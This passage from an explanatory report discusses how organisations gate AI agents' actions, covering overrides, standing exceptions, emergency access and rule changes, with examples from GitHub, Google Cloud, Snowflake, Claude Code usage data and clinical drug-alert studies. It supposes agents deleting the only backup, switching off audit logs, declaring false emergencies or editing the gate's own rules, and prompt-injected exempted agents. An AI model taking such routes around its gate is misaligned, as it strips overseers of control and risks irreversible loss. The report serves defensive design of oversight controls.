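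The groups were small, and Yan did not assign everyone to them at random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan put all new participants in the group with standing rules because it had too few people. That group had only 16 people from the first round, and they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than first-round participants in the group that decided everything, so the extra recruits do not account for the result. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which feature made the difference. The participants were lay people who spent about 11 minutes on an imaginary trip, so they had little at stake.

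Yan tested the proxy's classifier separately from the experiment, which used fixed labels and so was not affected by the classifier's errors. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user to review uncertain labels cut the share that could pass without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Only three of 120 tools had labels with low enough confidence to need this review. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that such a classifier should not serve as a security boundary on its own.

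### The case for and against overrides

A gate with a low error rate can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose the shop's gate handles 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. It blocks 89% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's classifier did with the testers' commands, and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rate Anthropic reported for real tool calls. It refuses about nine harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, so about four in five refusals are mistakes. Without an override, the people who proposed those 40 actions have to find another way or give up.

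Rules also can't cover every case. The shop might have a rule against deleting a database without a fresh backup, and then discover that an old copy of its customer records is open to the public internet. Deleting the copy at once would protect customers, but the rule treats it the same as the orders database. Two people who understand the situation could reasonably override the rule in this case.

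The argument against overrides is that they let the weaker check decide the outcome. Even if a gate correctly blocks a deletion, two tired approvers can let it through. Overrides also make an attacker's task easier. Instead of getting past the gate, the attacker has to persuade the approvers that it blocked the action by mistake, which they have often seen happen.

The earlier figures for the shop show that an override can lose money even with good approvers. Suppose two people must both agree to lift a refusal, and each independently catches 80% of harmful requests and approves 95% of harmless ones. On average, they release about 36 of the 40 harmless requests and 0.36 of the nine harmful ones. If a wrong refusal costs $500 and a harmful change costs $200,000, the override saves about $18,000 but loses about $71,000. It pays only if a harmful change costs less than about $50,000 or a wrong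 refusal costs more than about $2,000. With two approvers who behaved like Anthropic's testers, the loss would be about $1.3 million.

This calculation leaves out a third option, correcting the rule. If the gate keeps refusing sound requests because it mistakes test databases for live ones, the shop can have two people approve a better rule and test it on past requests. That takes longer than an override, but it fixes the fault for every later request, and nobody has to decide while a customer is waiting. The gate can also use better information. For example, when a command might discard unsaved work in a code repository, Anthropic's classifier now receives information about whether there is any such work.

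### Where each arrangement fits

Requiring both checks to agree suits rare actions that risk a large, permanent loss, if the gate can test something important. For the shop's deletion, the gate can compare the newest backup with the newest order more reliably than a person can, and the approvers can judge whether the repair makes sense. However, an error or outage in either check can block a sound repair.

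Referral is better when the gate cannot check the relevant facts and the possible loss is limited. For example, whether a customer deserves an $800 refund may depend on a phone call that no rule can check. Yan's results support referring few actions, and replacing "ask" with "allow" or "deny" wherever approvers nearly always give the same answer.

Treating approvals as a fact fits shared approval well. The shop can write rules that require one engineer and one manager for a deletion, two people for a large refund and nobody for a small one, and the gate enforces them consistently. However, somebody has to write those rules precisely and prevent the agent from accessing the approval records.

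An override is most useful when the gate often refuses sound actions, delay does harm, and the shop could repair the damage from a wrong release. If the gate blocks an urgent notice to 300 customers because it looks like a leak of their addresses, a manager who can see the recipients and the text should be able to send it. If an agent tries to delete the only backup, switch off the audit log or edit the gate's own rules, no approval should be able to override the refusal.

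## Exceptions, emergency access and other routes around a gate

An action can still run even if nobody has permission to override the gate's refusal. Suppose the shop's gate refuses to let the agent delete the only backup, and the shop allows no override. The deletion could go ahead anyway if the agent's account is exempt from the backup rule, if the engineer on call uses the emergency procedure, or if an administrator removes the rule that morning. With the override, that makes four routes by which an action can run without meeting the gate's rule:

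| Route | Who decides | How long it lasts | What record it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | An approver with permission to lift refusals | One action | The refused action, the gate's reason and the approver's reason |
| Exception | The owner of the rule, in advance | Until it expires or somebody withdraws it | Who asked for it, why, what it covers and when it ends, plus an entry for each action that used it |
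| Emergency access | The person dealing with the emergency, under a procedure agreed beforehand | Minutes or hours | An immediate alert, a log of everything the person did, and a later review |
| Change to the rule | Whoever may edit the gate's rules | Until the next change | The old and new text, the reason and the people who approved it |

With an override, someone at least considers the action about to run, but after an exception or rule change, nobody has to consider the actions that follow.

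### Bypass permissions on GitHub

A GitHub ruleset lists the rules a change must meet before it can enter a particular branch of a program's code, such as review by a colleague. Administrators can let some people, teams or apps skip these rules. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes two ways to do this. With a standard bypass, which GitHub compares to breaking the glass on a fire alarm, the user must choose to bypass the rules each time, and the audit log shows the choice prominently. With an exemption, the system "silently skips enforcement". GitHub suggests exemptions for trusted automation that makes many changes and for moving large amounts of code.

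The standard bypass is a standing permission to override the gate, while an exemption is a full exception to it. An exemption for moving code is no longer needed after the move, but an exemption for an agent has no natural end date. It also covers whatever the agent does later, including after a prompt injection or a change of model. Exempting a narrow kind of action is therefore safer than exempting an account.

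Since May 2026, administrators have been able to add individual users and service accounts to a repository's bypass list (GitHub, 2026). Before that, they had to create a team or role even for one person. The change makes bypasses easier to grant, but it may make the list easier to check, because a team on the list can gain members without anyone looking at the list again.

GitHub's *About rulesets* describes "delegated bypass" for rules that block certain content from entering a repository at all. A contributor whose change is blocked asks for permission, and people in named roles or teams decide. If they refuse, the contributor has to remove the content before trying again, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. Unlike a personal bypass, this keeps the proposer and the approver separate.

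Suppliers sometimes ask for exceptions too. Mintlify, whose software publishes documentation websites, tells customers to let its app bypass every ruleset that covers the branch if they want the app to merge changes automatically. Without the bypass, the app only proposes changes. The bypass may be reasonable for help pages, but if the shop kept its payment program on the same branch, the bypass would cover that too.

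An exception also needs an owner. At GitLab, another code-hosting company, the *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* requires the people who approve a policy to approve and track exceptions to it in a form an auditor can check. The shop could add an end date, after which the exception lapses unless somebody justifies it again.

### Emergency access

Sometimes waiting for approval does more harm than acting without it. If the order page goes down at 3 a.m. and only one engineer answers the phone, a rule that requires two approvers will keep the page down until morning.

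Google Cloud's Binary Authorization service checks packaged programs, known as container images, before they start, and blocks those that a customer's policy disallows. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes how the person starting a program can bypass this check by marking the request as an emergency. The program then runs even if the policy would have blocked it. The system logs every bypass, including those for programs that would have passed, and customers can set the log entry to trigger an alert.

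Logging unnecessary uses of the emergency route helps. If the shop reran the policy on last month's emergency deployments and found that most would have passed, it would know that people were using the route out of habit. But the person who needs the program to run also declares the emergency. If an agent writes the deployment requests, the shop has to make sure the agent cannot declare an emergency.

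On Cloud Run, another Google service, the user types a justification, which goes into the log. Google Cloud's instructions do not include approval by a second person. Google Cloud warns that if someone writes the justification directly into a service's configuration, all later deployments may bypass the check with that same justification attached. The emergency measure would then become a standing exception, logged under its original reason.

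Under Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, companies that keep their databases with Snowflake can require several people to approve sensitive operations. If all the approvers are unavailable, a faulty policy has locked out the administrators, or a security incident can't wait, the customer has to open a formal support ticket with Snowflake. An intruder with one administrator's password therefore can't use the emergency route alone, but the customer depends on how quickly the support staff respond and how well they check who is asking.

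A sensible procedure for the shop might let the on-call engineer act alone for one hour, with a temporary credential that works only for restoring service. The sales manager and the head of engineering would get a message as soon as she used it. The credential would not let her delete backups or switch off the log, since neither would bring the order page back. The next day, someone else would compare what she did with what the emergency required. Without that review, the record will help only after something has gone wrong.

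### Changing the rule itself

Anyone who can edit an approval rule can get around it without an override. If two people must approve the deletion of the orders database but one administrator can change "two" to "zero", that administrator alone can let the deletion through.

Snowflake requires every approval policy to include a rule that changes to the policy, its rules or its list of approvers also need approval. The same protection covers the single sign-on settings, because someone who controls those can log in as an approver. Nobody can delete an approver's account while it is part of an active policy. Resetting an approver's password or changing their email address by command also needs approval.

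By default, Snowflake requires two approvals, but a requester who is on the list of approvers can supply one of them. A customer can lower the number to one, which might let an administrator on the list approve her own change to the policy. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals for every rule and making the requirement for policy changes at least as strong as any other.

The reason for that last recommendation also applies to the other routes. For someone who wants to misuse the system, the number of people who have to agree is the smallest number that any route requires:

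people needed = min(approval, override, exception, emergency access, rule change)

Suppose the shop's deletion needs two approvals, lifting a refusal takes two people and changing a rule takes one. An intruder then needs to control only the administrator's account, and adding a third approver for deletions would not help. Emergency access has to require fewer people than the normal route, or it would be useless in an emergency. The alert, the time limit and the narrow credential have to make up for the smaller number of people.

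Snowflake's list of protected operations also includes changes to the guardrails on its AI features and to the period in which customers can recover deleted data. Shortening that period, like switching off a backup, does no harm until someone deletes data.

It also helps if the people a rule restricts can't change it. According to GitHub, nobody can edit an organisation-wide ruleset from the settings of a single repository. A team that dislikes the rule has to persuade somebody who can edit the organisation's settings.

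### How a narrow route becomes the usual one

Organisations usually open these routes for good reasons and expect people to use them rarely. Several pressures then widen them.

An engineer loses time when a gate refuses her request. Suppose the gate refuses 20 of her requests a month because a backup is too old, and each new backup takes 15 minutes. An exception would save her five hours a month. The shop would bear any loss of customers' orders, so she has a good reason to ask for the exception even if the shop would be better off without it.

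Exceptions also stay in force after they are needed, because an unneeded exception causes no trouble that would remind anyone to remove it. If the shop grants two exceptions a month and each lasts three months, about six will be in force at any time. If they never expire, there will be 72 after three years. If each one exempts a different 0.5% of the agents' actions, 3% of actions would skip the gate in the first case and 36% in the second.

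Approvers see one request at a time. Suppose each override saves $500 in delay and carries a 1 in 500 chance of a $200,000 loss, or $400 on average, so each request looks worth approving. But 300 such overrides a year cost $120,000 in expected losses, with a 45% chance of at least one large loss. A manager who saw the yearly total might prefer to spend $20,000 on a better rule, but someone approving a single request has no reason to consider that.

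Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code suggest that people who set their own permissions often give the agent very broad ones. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program that can itself run any code, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed almost all the limits in the first case, and about half did in the second.

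Clicking is easier than writing a rule. Sixty-two percent of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

These figures describe individual users, not exceptions that an organisation granted after a review. Some of those users probably work in disposable environments where skipping the checks does little harm, and the figures don't show how often harm followed. They do show that many people will switch off a check that interrupts them if they can.

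Anthropic's auto mode limits how much an exception can cover. While auto mode is on, it ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands still go through the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

An organisation can also take the choice away from individual users. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators set each of an agent's tools to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". "Always Allow" is still a standing exception, since the tool runs without prompting the user, but one list for the whole organisation is easier to review than hundreds of personal settings files.

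### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with people overriding automated refusals for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and displays an alert if it finds a problem. Doctors can usually dismiss the alert and continue.

Doctors override computerized alerts most of the time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. For drug interaction alerts, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed,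 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, included 44 studies and estimated a rate of 79.8%.

An override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were sound. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and the share depended heavily on the type of alert. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. The experts agreed with 92% of the drug-allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney-function overrides.

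Inappropriate overrides are also more dangerous. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. About four in five overrides were appropriate, so the inappropriate ones accounted for more than half of these actual or potential injuries.

The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts are of limited use. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed that the doctors did so. In two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. They gave no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

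The alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. An alert that prevents one serious error in 20 orders may be worth having even if doctors override it on the other 19.

In most of these systems, the doctor who wrote the order also dismisses the alert, so the evidence applies best to gates whose refusals an agent's user can override alone. Requiring a second person to approve the override might give very different results. A randomised trial in Philadelphia came close to testing this.

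### A trial of an alert that was hard to override

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the trial, which they and their colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed both.

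The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the usual phone call or to a new alert that blocked the order. The alert's text prohibited the combination except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the alert by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia. They used the second route only seven times, so most overrides involved a call to the pharmacy.

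Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not ordering the drug again within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the comparison group, the software recorded 148 times when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians gave the desired response in 13.5% of them. After adjustment, the odds of ordering the drug again were 88% lower with the alert. The real advantage over a phone call may be smaller, because a clinician who changed the order after a call half an hour later would probably have counted as a failure. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

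The university's ethics board had been so sure that the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. It eventually allowed the trial on condition that the researchers checked every month for unintended harm. They found four cases in the alert group. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient didn't get a needed preventive dose, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board still considered the cases serious enough to stop the trial early.

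Strom and Schinnar don't claim to know whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had counted the bleeding it prevented. Four cases among the 52 patients whose orders triggered an alert is a high rate, but four is a small number of cases.

The alert did allow an exception for urgent cases, but patients still missed treatment. A blocked clinician had to notice the exception, decide to use it and reach a pharmacist. The shop should therefore rehearse its own emergency procedure and find out how long an engineer takes to complete it at 3 a.m. The trial also shows that harm from refusals is easy to overlook, since the researchers found the four cases only because they looked for them.

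Experts still disagree about how often to use such blocks. Poly and colleagues recommend them for alerts about drug interactions, kidney problems and older patients, which doctors often override inappropriately. Strom, quoted by HCPLive, thinks they "should be used extremely judiciously", and only where there is no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects. His position seems the safer starting point for actions where delay can do serious harm. Few of the shop's deletions are so urgent that an hour's delay would matter, so it has more room for firm refusals.

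Stronger alerts do seem to have more effect on what people do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. This wasn't an experiment, and more serious problems tended to get stronger alerts, so alert strength can't explain the whole difference. But the 52,146 reminders changed only 517 prescriptions, and they must have taken up a good deal of attention.

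### What to measure

An organisation can notice a widening route early if it keeps a few figures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per refusal | Refusals that people lifted ÷ all refusals, for each rule | A high or rising share for one rule |
| Age of exceptions | Time since somebody last justified each one | Many that are older than the project they served |
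| Share of actions that met the gate | Actions the gate checked ÷ all actions in the target system's own log | A falling share, or a low one for risky actions |
| Harm after override | Overrides that led to a loss ÷ all overrides | A higher rate than for actions the gate allowed |
| Harm after refusal | Losses from delay or abandoned work ÷ refusals that stood | Any serious case |

Staff can use a safety check for nearly every task and still override most of its alerts. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps check each dose against a hospital's list of safe limits unless nurses run them in a basic mode. Staff used the check for 96.1% of infusions, above the recommended 95%, but overrode 96.4% of the alerts that allowed it. Institutions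 that met the 95% target had about the same override rate as those that fell short.

Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and they could not tell which overrides were appropriate. They credit the limits that staff could not override with 68% of the cases in which an alert led someone to reprogram the pump. That figure depends partly on their definition, because they count every alert from these limits as a success, although a nurse could also respond by leaving the safety check altogether.

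The importance of the 3.9% of infusions that skipped the check depends on which infusions they were. Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and 4% of all actions skip a gate that stops 89% of harmful ones. If the harmful actions are no more likely than others to skip the gate, about 1.5 of the ten will run. If two of them skip it, perhaps because people seek exceptions for actions the gate would block, about 2.9 will run. The shop should calculate the share that skips the gate separately for its riskiest actions. It should also count all actions in the database's own log, because the gate doesn't record actions that go around it.

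Harm after override is the measure closest to what the shop cares about, but it takes the longest to estimate. If 60 overrides in a quarter lead to no loss, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 5%. In medicine, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies examined clinical outcomes. The shop can learn more quickly by having someone who took no part in the decisions review a sample of overrides and judge whether each was justified by what the approver knew at the time.

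### From repeated overrides to a better rule

If reviewers keep finding that overrides of a rule were justified, the rule is probably wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* looked at 382 alerts about 20 drugs for which doctors often overrode the software. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers picked those drugs because they expected irrelevant alerts, so the figure doesn't apply to alerts in general, but it confirms that frequent overrides can help find bad rules.

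The faults can be simple. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make physicians check which medicines a new patient had been taking at home. It appeared if a physician opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it, so teaching physicians to take the alert more seriously would not have helped.

The reason people give for an override often shows what needs correcting. Doctors commonly dismiss allergy alerts because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of this tolerance to find alerts that should not have appeared.

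The shop could do the same. Suppose its gate refuses any deletion when the newest backup is more than an hour old, and people overrode 30 of those refusals last quarter. In 27 cases the approver wrote that the database was a test copy, and a reviewer confirms this. In the other three, the agent was deleting live data and the approver was in a hurry. Exempting the agent from the backup rule would end the interruptions, but it would also let those three deletions through without human review. A better rule would exempt only databases whose permanent identifiers are on a list of test copies. Before adopting it, the shop can run it on last quarter's requests to confirm that it allows the 27 and still refuses the three.

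The new rule needs the same approval as any other change to the gate. Adding a database to the list of test copies needs that approval too, because it now has the same effect as an exception. For the same reason, the gate should not relax a rule automatically after a certain number of overrides. If it did, an approver who accepted everything would gradually loosen the rules, and an attacker could do the same by repeatedly sending harmless requests that the rules block.

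Sometimes the overrides call for a stricter rule. If the reviewer had found that most of the 30 deletions involved live data, and the overrides were therefore mistaken, as the experts found with the kidney alerts, the shop would need to make the refusal harder to lift or show in the message how many orders the deletion would destroy. Once a corrected rule is in force, the shop should withdraw the exceptions people obtained because of the old one. Otherwise those accounts will keep skipping the check even though it no longer interferes with their work.
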